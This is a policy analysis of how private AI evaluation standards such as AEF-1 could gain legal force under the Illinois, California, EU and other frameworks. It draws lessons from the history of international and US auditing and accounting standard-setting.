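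California's scheme will arrive too late to help much with Illinois's first audits. California's agency has until 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty begins, to finish the criteria for IVOs, and auditors cannot apply until the application requirements exist. The California registry opens a year later. An Illinois developer might eventually cite its auditor's California designation as evidence of competence, but the Illinois Act does not oblige officials to accept it.

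The Act's wording on standards is just as open, requiring auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to an established body of rules for auditing financial statements, but the Act doesn't specify whether it means those rules. If it does, auditors will have guidance on planning their work and gathering evidence, though not on frontier AI. If it means whatever standards AI auditors generally accept, AEF-1 or the AI Assurance Levels could become relevant, but it would be hard to show that either is generally accepted yet. Both documents could also be relevant as "best practices".

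A court may have to decide whether an audit was adequate under the Illinois Act. In an earlier text of the bill, a developer that failed to have an audit performed as required faced a civil penalty, which only the Attorney General could seek. That text provided no penalty for a careless auditor. According to Morrison Foerster, penalties under the enacted law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. To challenge a poor audit, the Attorney General would presumably have to argue that it fell so far short of the Act's requirements that the developer hadn't met its duty. Both sides could cite private standards in that argument.

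Officials may also have trouble judging the audit. The report has to describe the methodology, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, but the developer may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These redactions can apply even when the Attorney General asks for access. Another clause exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature seems to have expected them to hold some, but it gave them no clear right to demand one.

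The independence rules are firmer. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the results. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, it could not hire Goodfire for this audit. OpenAI apparently could, because the rule covers only the developer that hires the auditor.

### Standards that developers adopt for themselves

A private standard could take effect in Illinois before any court interprets "generally accepted". The Act requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It then requires them to comply with those frameworks.

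Suppose a developer promises in its framework to give every outside evaluator the minimum access that AEF-1 specifies. If it then allows one evaluator only two days of limited querying, it may have violated its framework and could face a civil penalty. The auditor would have a specific promise to check, and the Attorney General could enforce that promise without endorsing AEF-1.

California's existing law similarly requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework that covers how they incorporate standards. Such a requirement may be the quickest way for a private standard to gain legal force, because no agency has to assess the standard. But the developer keeps most of the control, since it can leave the standard out, describe it too vaguely to be breached, or change the framework later. Under the Illinois Act, a developer that makes a material change only has to publish the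 new version and a justification within 30 days.

Illinois will also accept compliance with certain federal requirements in place of its own. The state agency, in consultation with the Attorney General, can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents as equivalent. A developer that declares that it intends to follow one then counts as complying with the Act to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. A private standard cannot be designated itself, but a federal regulation that incorporated one might be, if it also had equivalent rules on incident reporting and independent audits. Ordinary guidance from NIST would probably not qualify, because it doesn't require audits.

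### Other states and Congress

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, is one of several other approaches to IVOs that Kalkar and colleagues describe. It created a pilot programme in which the state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Because the state decides who is qualified and what level of risk they assess against, a private standard would matter mainly if the state borrowed from it or let the IVOs use it as a method.

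Virginia's HB 797 is more cautious and has a state commission assess whether IVOs would be feasible and useful. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would create a voluntary licence for organisations that show they are independent of the AI industry and have rigorous methods for the risks they assess.

Two federal proposals would close the gap that Illinois left:

- The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce.
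- A discussion draft from June 2026, the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act", would have IVOs assess frontier models for catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, would be the main licensing authority.

In both cases a federal body would decide who may do the work, and it would need a basis for judging applicants. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the state and federal bills acknowledge the lack of standards for assessing AI tools or IVOs themselves. The bills rely instead on existing guidance from standards bodies, governments and academics. A private standard that was ready when a licensing office opened could therefore have a large influence, even if Congress never mentioned it.

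By October 2026 the FRONTIER AI Act had some support from both parties but was still waiting for a House committee vote. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, had called for one in September. Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise, by November 2026, on whether California should require embedded evaluators and set standards for an adequate AI audit. Such standards would address what counts as an adequate audit, which both California laws leave largely to the agency. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

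Six leading AI companies also signed a White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Because the accord is voluntary, a company would not break any law by hiring a weak auditor. The accord could still create demand for a standard if the signatories wanted to show that their auditors were credible.

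### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives developers a greater legal benefit for following an approved standard than the American laws do for following a private evaluation standard. Under Article 40, a general-purpose AI model that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the duties in the Act that the standard covers.

AEF-1 could not obtain this status directly, because only the recognised European standards bodies can produce a harmonised standard. One of their committees could borrow from AEF-1, but its authors would then lose control over the wording.

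Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models, to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The article doesn't name a protocol or require an outsider to run the tests. Standards work under the Act began with the Commission's 2023 request to the European standards bodies, which covered high-risk AI systems, such as certain recruitment systems, and not general-purpose models. A quality management standard for those systems would not specify how long an evaluator should spend trying to make a frontier model assist with a cyberattack.

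Article 55 lets developers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A developer that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate means of complying. It could cite a private standard as part of that case, and the Commission would decide whether the standard was adequate.

Independent experts drafted the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in a process organised by the Commission's AI Office. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to using independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. They do not need external evaluators if the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the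 extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the code, a qualified evaluator needs expertise in the relevant risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and suitable information security. The code does not set up a register or accreditation scheme, so the developer again makes the first judgement about who qualifies. Unlike Illinois, the EU has a specialist regulator, the AI Office, that can question the choice without first bringing a court case. The AI Office's workshop on requirements for evaluators may eventually give developers more precise criteria.

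The Commission can also choose the evaluator itself. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a general-purpose model either to assess compliance, when the information from the developer is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It may appoint experts to do this work, including members of the scientific panel that advises it, but they must be independent of AI providers. The article doesn't prescribe a method. The Commission has to set the detailed arrangements in further legal acts, so it could use those acts to require a private standard for evaluations done on its behalf. That requirement wouldn't bind evaluators hired by developers.

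### The United Kingdom and India

No UK statute requires frontier developers to undergo independent evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models through agreements with developers. The institute can follow a private standard in its own work, but this would not give the standard legal effect for anyone else.

In India, the guidelines of the national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, bind only the auditors on its official panel. This gives CERT-In a defined group of auditors to hold to its rules, which Illinois lacks. CERT-In could make a private standard binding on those auditors by writing it into the guidelines, but a developer that used an evaluator outside the panel would need some other reason to insist on the standard.

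### Duties, evaluators and standards by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction | Duty to be evaluated | Who qualifies evaluators | Standard named |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | None | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | None: the agency must identify and consider existing standards |
| California, AB 1405 | None | Auditors register without a competence test; the Board of Accountancy licenses accountants | "Widely recognized industry standards"; AICPA standards for accountants |
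| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual compliance audit for large frontier developers from 2028 | No designated authority: developers choose, subject to enforcement | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", undefined |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | Pilot programme | The state selects up to five IVOs | Risk standards set by the state |
| United States, federal | None in force; the FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months | Nobody yet; the bill would have IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce | None in force |
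| European Union | Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk; signatories to the code also commit to external evaluators, with exceptions | Developers at first, under the AI Office's supervision; the Commission for its own evaluations | No specific standard; developers can rely on the code until a harmonised standard exists |
| United Kingdom | None | No statutory scheme | None |
| India, CERT-In guidelines | The guidelines bind panel auditors, not developers | CERT-In, through its official panel | CERT-In's own guidelines |

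## How did international audit standards win acceptance?

The International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) set out how an auditor should plan the examination of a company's accounts, gather evidence and report the result. A private body, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), writes them. It cannot require anyone to use them, but most countries now use them in some form. Securities regulators gave the standards a lasting endorsement about thirty years after the first drafts, and an earlier endorsement had lapsed.

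### A committee of accountants

In October 1977, 63 accountancy bodies from 49 countries founded the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC). Its council set up an auditing committee, which first met in New York in March 1978. In *The IAPC's International Auditing Guidelines and its controversial IAG 13*, Zeff (2020) reconstructed the committee's early years from its minutes and former members' recollections. Nearly all its members were partners in audit firms, and the first chairman came from Arthur Andersen, a large American firm. The American accountants' institute paid the rent on IFAC's offices. Until 1997 the committee had one employee at a time, and major American audit firms lent it the first five. The committee met in private and didn't publish its votes.

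The committee called its texts "guidelines", and they did not override any country's own rules. Where national rules differed, IFAC's member bodies were supposed to work towards the guideline "when and to the extent practicable". Robert Sempier, IFAC's executive director until 1991, and his co-authors later suggested that countries may have accepted the guidelines early because they were general and advisory.

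In 1987 IFAC surveyed its member bodies about its audit guidelines. Of the 63 that replied, 40 said they had adopted the guidelines in substance, had national rules that conformed to them, or used them as a main reference or basis for national standards. Another 11 considered them when writing national standards, seven had done nothing, and five did not comment. Because IFAC was asking its own members about its own guidelines, the results probably overstate adoption. Even so, many countries were relying on the guidelines to some degree before any international body of regulators had endorsed them.

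Agreement was harder when a guideline was specific. In 1983 the committee voted on a guideline for what an auditor's report should contain. The Dutch accountants' institute told its member not to vote in favour, because Dutch rules forbade auditors to mention auditing standards in their reports. The committee satisfied the Canadian member by leaving the text loose enough to allow Canada's practice. The guideline passed by ten votes to two, but Justin Fryer, a later chairman, said it had failed to give the world a single standard.

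In 1985 Fryer told committee members that their first duty was to the public, not to their own country's standards. His successor, Alan Talbot, recalled that one member followed this rule and his country sacked him for it. The committee could not protect its members from the national bodies that had nominated them.

### The first endorsement

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, began studying the guidelines in 1987. It wanted companies to be able to sell shares and bonds abroad more easily, and common auditing standards would help. In 1988 an official of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told the committee that the guidelines were incomplete and not binding, and that they allowed too many options.

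The committee revised five guidelines in response to suggestions from IOSCO. In July 1991 it also voted, nine to two, to call all of them "standards". The American member argued that the new name would make them easier to promote to bodies like IOSCO.

In October 1992, the regulators in IOSCO agreed in *A Resolution Concerning International Standards on Auditing* (1992) to recommend accepting audits under the ISAs as an alternative to audits under domestic standards when foreign companies offered securities. The resolution listed 25 standards by number and three drafts that IOSCO expected the committee to finish soon.

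The list left out the standard on the auditor's report, which had split the committee in 1983. IOSCO also made no recommendation on IFAC's standards for auditors' qualifications and independence, because its members did not agree that these met regulators' concerns. Regulators were more willing to let accountants describe how to do an audit than define their own independence. Critics of AEF-1, the AI evaluators' standard, have similarly focused on its conflict-of-interest rules.

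IOSCO had endorsed particular editions of the standards, which accountants continued to revise. According to a later note on the resolution, IOSCO suspended its implementation because the standards it listed "no longer exist". It did not revoke the resolution, since talks with IFAC were continuing. A regulator can avoid this problem by accepting a set of standards along with any later revisions. But it then has to trust whoever writes those revisions, and in the early 1990s nobody outside the accounting profession supervised the standard-setters.

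### Enron and the reforms of 2003

IFAC began to open up its auditing standards committee shortly before it had to. IAS Plus' *IFAC changes its structure for setting auditing standards* (November 2001) reported that the committee would become the IAASB, meet in public and grow from 14 members to 18. Ten would come from IFAC's member bodies, five from international audit firms, and three would not be auditors.

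Within days Enron, an American energy company with badly misleading accounts, filed for bankruptcy. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed the following year. Other scandals followed, and governments in many countries tightened their regulation of accountants. In November 2002, IFAC's president told the profession's world congress that accountants needed to move towards mixed regulation, in which the profession would no longer be its own sole regulator.

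IFAC then negotiated with IOSCO, the Basel Committee of banking supervisors, the European Commission, the World Bank and others. These talks led to IFAC's *Reform Proposals* (2003), which its council approved that November, according to Accounting Today's *IFAC Adopts Audit Quality Reform* (2003).

IFAC and the regulators both had reasons to settle. IFAC could see governments taking over parts of the profession's work, and in the United States, Congress had already created a public oversight board for auditors, the PCAOB. The regulators also stood to lose if the ISAs failed. IFAC reported at the time that Scott Taub, who chaired the responsible IOSCO committee, had told its council that many jurisdictions already based their local standards on IFAC's work. Reforming the existing standard-setter was probably easier than building another one and persuading all those countries to switch.

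### How the oversight worked

The reforms created two bodies above the standard-setting boards, the Monitoring Group and the Public Interest Oversight Board (PIOB). The Monitoring Group brought together the international regulators and public bodies that had negotiated with IFAC, and it had no legal personality. Its members chose the PIOB's members, and the group oversaw the whole system. The PIOB started work in 2005.

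The PIOB had at most ten members, and practising auditors could not join. At least one member was supposed to have recent senior experience in private-sector auditing, so that the board would understand what it was overseeing.

IFAC's nominating committee picked each candidate for the IAASB with a PIOB observer present, and IFAC's board passed the name on to the PIOB. The PIOB could then approve the candidate or reject them for good cause, giving its reasons. It could also ask for the removal of a board's chair, though this required a two-thirds vote.

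The PIOB had less control over the standards themselves. It could attend meetings, suggest topics, check whether the IAASB had consulted properly and publish its concerns. It could reject the IAASB's terms of reference, but IFAC would write the replacement. It could not give technical advice on a standard or stop the IAASB from issuing one.

Regulators could comment on drafts through the Monitoring Group's members. If the IAASB did not act on a comment, it was supposed to explain why to the member that had passed it on. Regulators still did not have to use the finished standards, because the reforms left endorsement and adoption to each organisation and to national bodies.

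IFAC agreed to cover the PIOB's costs for five years. These were expected to be at most $1.5 million a year at first. Both sides thought others should pay at least half, and IFAC promised to look for contributors.

### Rewriting the standards for regulators

Better oversight did not make the standards easier to enforce. IOSCO (2007) said it reviewed whether each proposed standard was comprehensive, clear and enforceable by regulators. IOSCO was still working out the conditions under which it could endorse the ISAs again, and said the IAASB's responses to public interest concerns would affect the decision.

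The IAASB was already rewriting the ISAs in its Clarity Project. The main change was to separate what an auditor must do from the explanation of how to do it. If the two are mixed, an inspector can hardly penalise an auditor for ignoring a sentence that might only be advice. Much of the guidance on AI evaluation has the same problem. *IAASB Nears Completion of Redrafting Project as Acceptance of Int'l Standards Grows* (Hamilton, 2008) reported that the project had been a major focus for IOSCO and SEC officials over the previous two years. The new texts applied to accounting periods starting on or after 15 December 2009.

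On 11 June 2009, IOSCO (2009) endorsed replacing the old ISAs with the clarified ones. It encouraged securities regulators to accept audits performed under the clarified ISAs for cross-border offerings and listings. For purely domestic companies, it encouraged the authorities to consider the ISAs when setting national standards. It recognised that both decisions depended on local circumstances.

This was more cautious than the 1992 resolution, which had recommended that members take all necessary steps to accept ISA audits for foreign issuers. Unlike that resolution, however, it also covered domestic companies.

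IOSCO noted that many securities regulators already accepted ISA audits. Its statement therefore partly confirmed existing practice and can't be the main reason countries used the standards. It probably mattered most to undecided regulators who wanted to know that others had looked at the new texts.

### A rule-maker that the profession paid for and staffed

The Monitoring Group reviewed the new system in 2009 and 2010. It concluded in its *Review of the IFAC Reforms* (2010) that IFAC and the others had made virtually all of the changes, but it doubted that the changes went far enough.

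IFAC still reserved 15 of the IAASB's 18 seats for people nominated by its member bodies or by the big audit networks. About half the members were formally "non-practitioners", which generally meant only that they had not worked as auditors for three years. The category could include employees of the firms' own associations and retired partners whose income still depended on their old firm. Members worked 400 to 600 unpaid hours a year, which is easier for someone whose employer has an interest in the outcome. The Monitoring Group also worried that technical advisers might be doing some of the board members' work.

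Funding was a related problem because IFAC still paid for most of the PIOB's work, although an arrangement resembling a blind trust gave it no say over how the PIOB spent the money. The European Commission had agreed to contribute €1.2 million for 2010 to 2013. Some of the promised safeguards were also missing, since the boards had not fully arranged to give individual Monitoring Group members reasons for rejecting their comments.

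Keeping the boards inside IFAC had practical advantages. The Monitoring Group acknowledged that using the existing boards had allowed improvements to be introduced more quickly. Standard-setting also needs people who know how audits work, and many of them work for audit firms. But a membership organisation tends to look after its members, and the Monitoring Group was unsure whether any safeguards could fully overcome this. It was most worried about IFAC's separate ethics board, whose rules on auditors' independence affect what services the firms can sell.

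The Monitoring Group did not judge the quality of the standards, so its review cannot show that the profession's influence made them worse. The group was partly concerned about confidence in the standards. Regulators have less reason to rely on a standard, even a good one, if they cannot tell whose interests shaped it.

### The reply: new boards and a separate foundation

The Monitoring Group returned to the problem in 2015 and held a public consultation in 2017, which drew 179 responses. It published its recommendations in July 2020 in *Strengthening the International Audit and Ethics Standard-Setting System*.

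Under the new design, each board has 16 paid members, and no more than five may be audit practitioners. A practitioner is anyone who has worked for an accounting firm, or was otherwise affiliated with one, in the four years before appointment. A partner who retired five years ago counts as an outsider, so the old criticism has not disappeared, but far fewer current auditors can sit on the boards.

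The board needs 11 votes out of 16 to issue a draft or a final standard, so it can pass one even if all five practitioners vote against it. Under the three-quarters rule that the first auditing committee used, a 16-member board would need 12 votes, and five practitioners could block any standard. The Monitoring Group chose a two-thirds threshold to prevent this.

The PIOB now runs the nomination process through its own committee and appoints the members. Previously, it could only approve or reject IFAC's choices. It also issues a public certificate for each new standard, confirming that the board followed due process and that the standard is responsive to the public interest.

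A certificate is weaker than a veto because the standard-setting board keeps final responsibility for approving the standard. If the PIOB refuses to certify a standard, it must publish its reasons, which cannot be a technical disagreement. The board then decides how to resolve the matter, including whether to revise the standard. The Monitoring Group expected refusals to be very unlikely, because the PIOB would raise its concerns during drafting. A board would probably find it hard to promote an uncertified standard to regulators, since they appointed the PIOB.

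On 1 January 2023 the boards also left IFAC for a separate foundation, the International Foundation for Ethics and Audit (IFEA). According to IFEA (2025), the foundation has three members: the Monitoring Group, the PIOB and IFAC. The members appoint its trustees, and the PIOB nominates four of them. IFAC therefore kept a formal role but lost sole control of the organisation that houses the boards.

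The Monitoring Group made less progress on funding. It hoped to reduce the profession's share of the PIOB's budget to below half within two years, almost the same goal that IFAC and the regulators had set in 2003. Meanwhile, IFAC would continue to fund the standard-setting boards, but others would decide how to spend the money. Anders, writing in the magazine of the accountants' body CPA Australia, pointed out that the proposals did not identify a long-term source of funding. Investors and regulators benefit from good auditing standards whether or not they contribute, which helps explain why the profession went on paying.

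The regulators remain involved. In March 2026, Emily Fitts, a senior accounting official at the SEC, became chair of the Monitoring Group (Monitoring Group, 2026). The investment firm Sarasin & Partners (2026) pointed out that she formally holds the post as IOSCO's representative. Auditors of American listed companies follow the PCAOB's standards, so the group's oversight can involve officials whose own country does not require the ISAs.

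### Endorsement was not adoption

IOSCO's statement did not change any country's law. The European Union shows that endorsement can fall far short of adoption, even where a legislature has prepared for adoption.

Article 26 of the EU's 2006 Audit Directive lets the European Commission adopt the ISAs for the audits that EU law requires. Once the Commission adopts a standard, auditors in every member state must follow it. Until then, each country may apply its own standard on the same subject. The Commission can adopt an ISA only if the standard-setter developed it with due process, public oversight and transparency, and it is generally accepted internationally. The standard must also contribute to the quality of company accounts and serve the European public good.

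The PIOB had started work the year before, so the ISAs at least had public oversight. The condition of international acceptance is more of a problem, because it allows the EU to follow other countries but makes it hard for the EU to go first. If every large jurisdiction took the same position, a new standard in any field would have difficulty gaining acceptance.

In 2003, Accountancy Age's *Board to oversee audit standards* reported that European audit firms would have to use IFAC's standards by 2005. But in June 2009 the Commission was still consulting on whether to adopt them, and had published an independent study of the costs and benefits, according to Corporate Law and Governance's *Europe* (2009). That October, the Committee of European Securities Regulators (CESR) supported adoption in its *Consultation on the Adoption of International Standards on Auditing* (2009). The Commission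 does not appear to have used its power to adopt them since.

Member states could adopt the ISAs without waiting for the Commission. The United Kingdom, then in the EU, already used them, and in 2009 its authorities had to decide whether to adopt the clarified versions or wait for the Commission to act. John Kellas, a former IAASB chair, told The Accountant that waiting could mean "falling back a bit" from a position of high compliance. National adoption may have weakened the case for EU action, because member states could get much of the benefit without it. Under the EU's AI Act, national adoption would be a poor substitute for EU action, because the Commission itself supervises general-purpose models.

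Countries outside the EU also decided one at a time whether to adopt the standards. IFAC's members, the national accountancy bodies, helped because they had to promote the standards at home and often had a say in writing national rules. The AI Evaluator Forum has no comparable network of national bodies.

The finance library Altiorem, in *International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB)*, puts the number of jurisdictions that use the IAASB's standards at more than 130. "Use" can mean quite different things:

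- The British regulator reissues the ISAs as its own standards and adds requirements for the United Kingdom.
- Australia adds marked national paragraphs and gives the resulting standards legal force.
- In the United States, the accountants' institute bases its standards for unlisted companies largely on the ISAs, while the PCAOB writes separate ones for listed companies.
- Other countries keep their own standards and treat the ISAs as a reference.

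An audit in Sydney may therefore include steps that an audit in London does not, although both follow the ISAs. National authorities seem to have accepted a foreign text more easily because they could add to it. The figure of 130 shows that the ISAs are the common starting point for auditing, but not that 130 regulators would accept each other's audits.

### A new subject: sustainability reports

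In the 2020s the IAASB took its system into a new field. Companies had begun to publish information on matters such as their carbon emissions, and investors wanted someone independent to check it. Accountants did some of this work, but so did engineers and environmental consultants. IOSCO, the Financial Stability Board and the PIOB all called for standards that any of these professions could use, according to IAASB and IESBA (2025). (IESBA is the ethics board.)

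The IAASB approved the project in September 2022 and the finished standard, ISSA 5000, in September 2024. Two years is fast for an international standard, about a year less than NTIA's figure for ISO/IEC. The board already had general assurance standards to build on, staff, and an established consultation procedure. Two years would still be slow for AI evaluation if standards in that field become outdated as quickly as Manheim and colleagues argue.

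Official support followed almost at once. IOSCO (2024), which had taken part in the IAASB's consultations throughout, issued a statement of support on 12 November. The standard responded to the main points in a report IOSCO had published the year before. The same month, the PIOB (2024) certified the standard and published the issues it had raised during drafting. The companion ethics standards had been certified by January 2025, when IOSCO called on its members to "apply or be informed by" them, according to IESBA's *Global Ethics Sustainability Standards* (2025).

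It took decades for the ISAs to win this kind of support. The regulators had requested ISSA 5000, commented on it and appointed the people who certified it, so they had few reasons to object. They also knew the board from its work on audits, whereas a new board for AI evaluation would start without that record.

Adoption has again been slower and less even. Australia issued its own version of ISSA 5000 in January 2025. In Europe, the Commission has a separate power to adopt standards for checking sustainability reports. In November 2025 the board was still trying to persuade Europeans to use ISSA 5000, and argued that a single global standard would reduce the regulatory burden and make the reports easier to understand (IAASB, 2025). The standard generally applies to reporting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so by October 2026 there was little experience of how well it worked.

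Opening ISSA 5000 to every profession also revived an old argument. IFAC (2024) welcomed the standard but warned that investors and consumers would be less well protected if regulators did not hold all providers to consistent requirements. IFAC's members would gain from such a requirement, since they compete with the other providers and already follow detailed ethics and quality rules. The warning may still be correct, because even if a standard requires an engineering firm to have sound quality controls, someone has to check that it does. California's AB 1405 raises a similar issue for AI by giving accountants special treatment.

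### What came before acceptance, and what came after

Several of the safeguards that people now associate with the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) came after regulators had begun to rely on the standards.

| Condition | IOSCO's 1992 resolution | IOSCO's 2009 statement | After the 2020 reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comprehensive set of standards | Yes, with three still in draft | Yes | Yes |
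| Regulators comment on drafts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requirements clearly separated from advice | No | Yes | Yes |
| Public board meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight independent of the profession | No | Yes, by the PIOB | Yes, with a certificate for each standard |
| Current auditors in a minority | No | About half | At most five of 16 |
| Board outside the accountants' federation | No | No | Yes, since 2023 |
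| Oversight funded mainly from outside the profession | No oversight body | No | A goal, with no long-term source identified in 2020 |

Independence still needs attention from the start. The 1992 endorsement came without public oversight, but it covered only foreign issuers, excluded the rules on auditors' independence and soon lapsed. After Enron, regulators made public oversight a condition of acceptance. They accepted the ISAs before the board was free of the profession's money and influence, but kept pressing for that independence afterwards. The Monitoring Group could keep pressing because it had a continuing role, including the right to review the whole system. A regulator that recognised an AI evaluation standard without such a right would find it harder to ask for improvements later.

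Some of the most important conditions for acceptance were independent of IFAC's structure. Company law in many countries already required audits, so demand for them did not depend on the ISAs. Regulators had a practical reason to agree on a common set of standards because companies wanted to raise money abroad. When IOSCO asked in 2007 whether regulators could enforce the standards, many of its members had the power to act against a company whose audit was inadequate.

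## When have regulators attached conditions to private standards or taken the work over?

On 25 April 2003, the SEC, the American securities regulator, renewed its recognition of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private board that writes accounting standards. But on the same day it ended the accounting profession's control of auditing standards for listed companies by clearing the new Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to start work. Accounting standards cover how a company prepares its accounts, and auditing standards cover how an outside auditor checks them. The closest equivalents in AI would be rules on how a developer reports its risks and rules on how an evaluator tests what the developer reports.

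### Accounting standards stayed private, with conditions

American securities law lets the SEC write accounting rules itself, but the SEC has mostly left this to private bodies. When FASB began work in 1973, the SEC announced that it would treat the board's standards as "authoritative" unless the SEC decided otherwise. It reasoned that private expertise and resources would benefit investors. FASB also looked more independent than the committee of practising accountants it replaced, because its members worked full-time and had to leave their previous employers.

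Enron put this arrangement under strain. The company had kept debts out of its accounts partly by using separate entities, and FASB had been working on the relevant rules since the early 1980s without settling them. In section 108 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, Congress set conditions that a private body must meet before the SEC may treat its accounting standards as "generally accepted":

- It is a private entity with a board of trustees who serve the public interest. Most of the trustees must have no ties to a registered audit firm, now or in the previous two years.
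- Its funding comes from the fee system in section 109 of the Act.
- It has procedures for promptly considering changes, by majority vote, when new accounting issues or business practices emerge.
- When it adopts standards, it considers the need to keep them current and how far convergence with international standards would serve the public and investors.

The SEC must also find that the body can help improve financial reporting and protect investors.

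The two-year rule on trustees covers the people who appoint and fund the board, but not the past employment of the members who write the standards. The Monitoring Group's 2020 design for international audit standards was stricter, because it applied its limits to the writers and set a four-year period.

FASB's trustees had already moved to a simple majority in 2002, lowering the threshold for passing a standard from five votes out of seven to four. This makes it easier to act quickly, but also to pass a standard that nearly half the board thinks is wrong. A regulator might reasonably accept that risk for AI evaluation, where methods can become outdated within months.

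Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act ended FASB's need to ask audit firms for money, a problem that international audit standard-setters have never solved. FASB had relied on donations and on selling its publications. The Act requires companies that issue securities to pay an annual fee, which may not exceed the standard-setter's recoverable expenses. The SEC described the aim as "an independent, stable source of funding", subject to its own review. The change also made FASB more dependent on the SEC.

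In its policy statement, the SEC (2003) concluded that FASB and its parent foundation met the criteria, but its test was not very demanding. The SEC accepted the information it received that most trustees were independent, and relied on its "past relationship" with the foundation to conclude that the foundation served the public interest. It granted recognition before the fee system was running, expecting the money to follow. It didn't have to consult the public, because a policy statement is not a rule. Thirty years of working with FASB probably made this approach seem safe, but a regulator dealing with an unfamiliar body would need to check more of the facts itself.

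The SEC also asked for things that the criteria did not mention. It expected the foundation to notify it before appointing a trustee or board member and to consider its views, although the foundation would make the final choice. It also expected FASB to take up urgent issues referred by SEC staff. If FASB could not resolve an issue in time, it was supposed to tell the SEC promptly and help find another way to protect investors. In return, the SEC promised not to dictate the outcome of FASB's projects, as long as the outcome was in the interest of investor protection.

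The SEC's recognition covers standards that FASB has not written yet, so, unlike IOSCO's 1992 resolution on audit standards, it does not lapse when the standards change. The SEC can safely trust FASB in advance because it can still overrule FASB, write its own standards or recognise a second body. It has rarely rejected a FASB standard, but in 1978 it refused to make oil and gas companies follow one, and FASB suspended most of that standard the next year.

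### Auditing standards left the profession's hands

Accountants had kept far more control over auditing. Until 2003, a committee of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, wrote the auditing standards for listed companies. From the late 1970s the institute also ran a peer review programme, in which one audit firm examined another's quality controls every three years. A Public Oversight Board supervised the programme, but the board had no legal powers and the profession funded it.

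The largest audit firms reviewed one another, and none ever failed a review. Weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Arthur Andersen released a clean peer review by Deloitte that had not covered the Enron audit. In 2000 the oversight board planned to examine whether firms were obeying the rules on auditors' independence, but the AICPA section that funded the board refused to pay for the work. The AICPA's disciplinary process was also slow because it usually waited for any lawsuit over an audit to finish.

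Peer review can help a firm that wants to improve, but these firms had little reason to be harsh with each other. The same would be true of the few organisations that evaluate frontier AI if they reviewed each other, because a reviewer might expect the organisation it reviews to review it the following year.

Congress responded by taking control away from the profession and giving the PCAOB power over both the standards and the firms. The PCAOB is formally a private corporation and receives no money from Congress. Its income comes from fees on listed companies, investment companies, broker-dealers and accounting firms, as *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025) explains. But the SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget.

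In early 2003, the AICPA was still proposing a standard for audits of public companies, which it announced as its standards committee's "first step to implement" part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. SEC staff (2003) objected that the announcement created a misleading impression.

The Act allowed the PCAOB to adopt standards proposed by a professional group, but in April 2003 the board decided to write its own. In the meantime, it adopted the AICPA's existing standards, as they stood on 16 April, as interim rules. Until the board had its own rules, *Public Law 107–204* (2002), the formal text of the Act, defined an audit by reference to "then-applicable generally accepted auditing and related standards". Illinois's AI law now relies on a similar phrase, but no body has the job of replacing it.

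Some of the interim standards lasted about twenty years, and the PCAOB replaced several of the most basic ones only in 2024. The takeover therefore changed who controlled and enforced the standards long before it changed much of their wording. Congress seems to have objected less to what the standards said than to the people who enforced them.

The PCAOB added three powers that the profession's own system had lacked:

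- **Registration:** A firm may not audit a US-listed company unless it registers with the PCAOB. This amounts to licensing.
- **Inspection:** PCAOB staff examine a sample of each firm's audits. The Act requires an inspection every year for firms with more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years for the others.
- **Discipline:** The PCAOB can demand documents and testimony, fine firms and individuals, bar people from the work and revoke a firm's registration.

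These powers also support FASB. The U.S. Code (2019) defines "professional standards" for auditors to include accounting principles from the recognised private body. If a company misapplies a FASB standard and its auditor carelessly approves the accounts, the PCAOB can act against the auditor.

### The PCAOB's position in 2026

In November 2026 the PCAOB was still inspecting and disciplining auditors, but Congress was considering whether to abolish it. A first attempt failed in 2025, after the House voted 215 to 214 in May for a budget bill that would have moved the PCAOB's work to the SEC. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*, the Senate parliamentarian decided that this was a policy change, which would need 60 votes.

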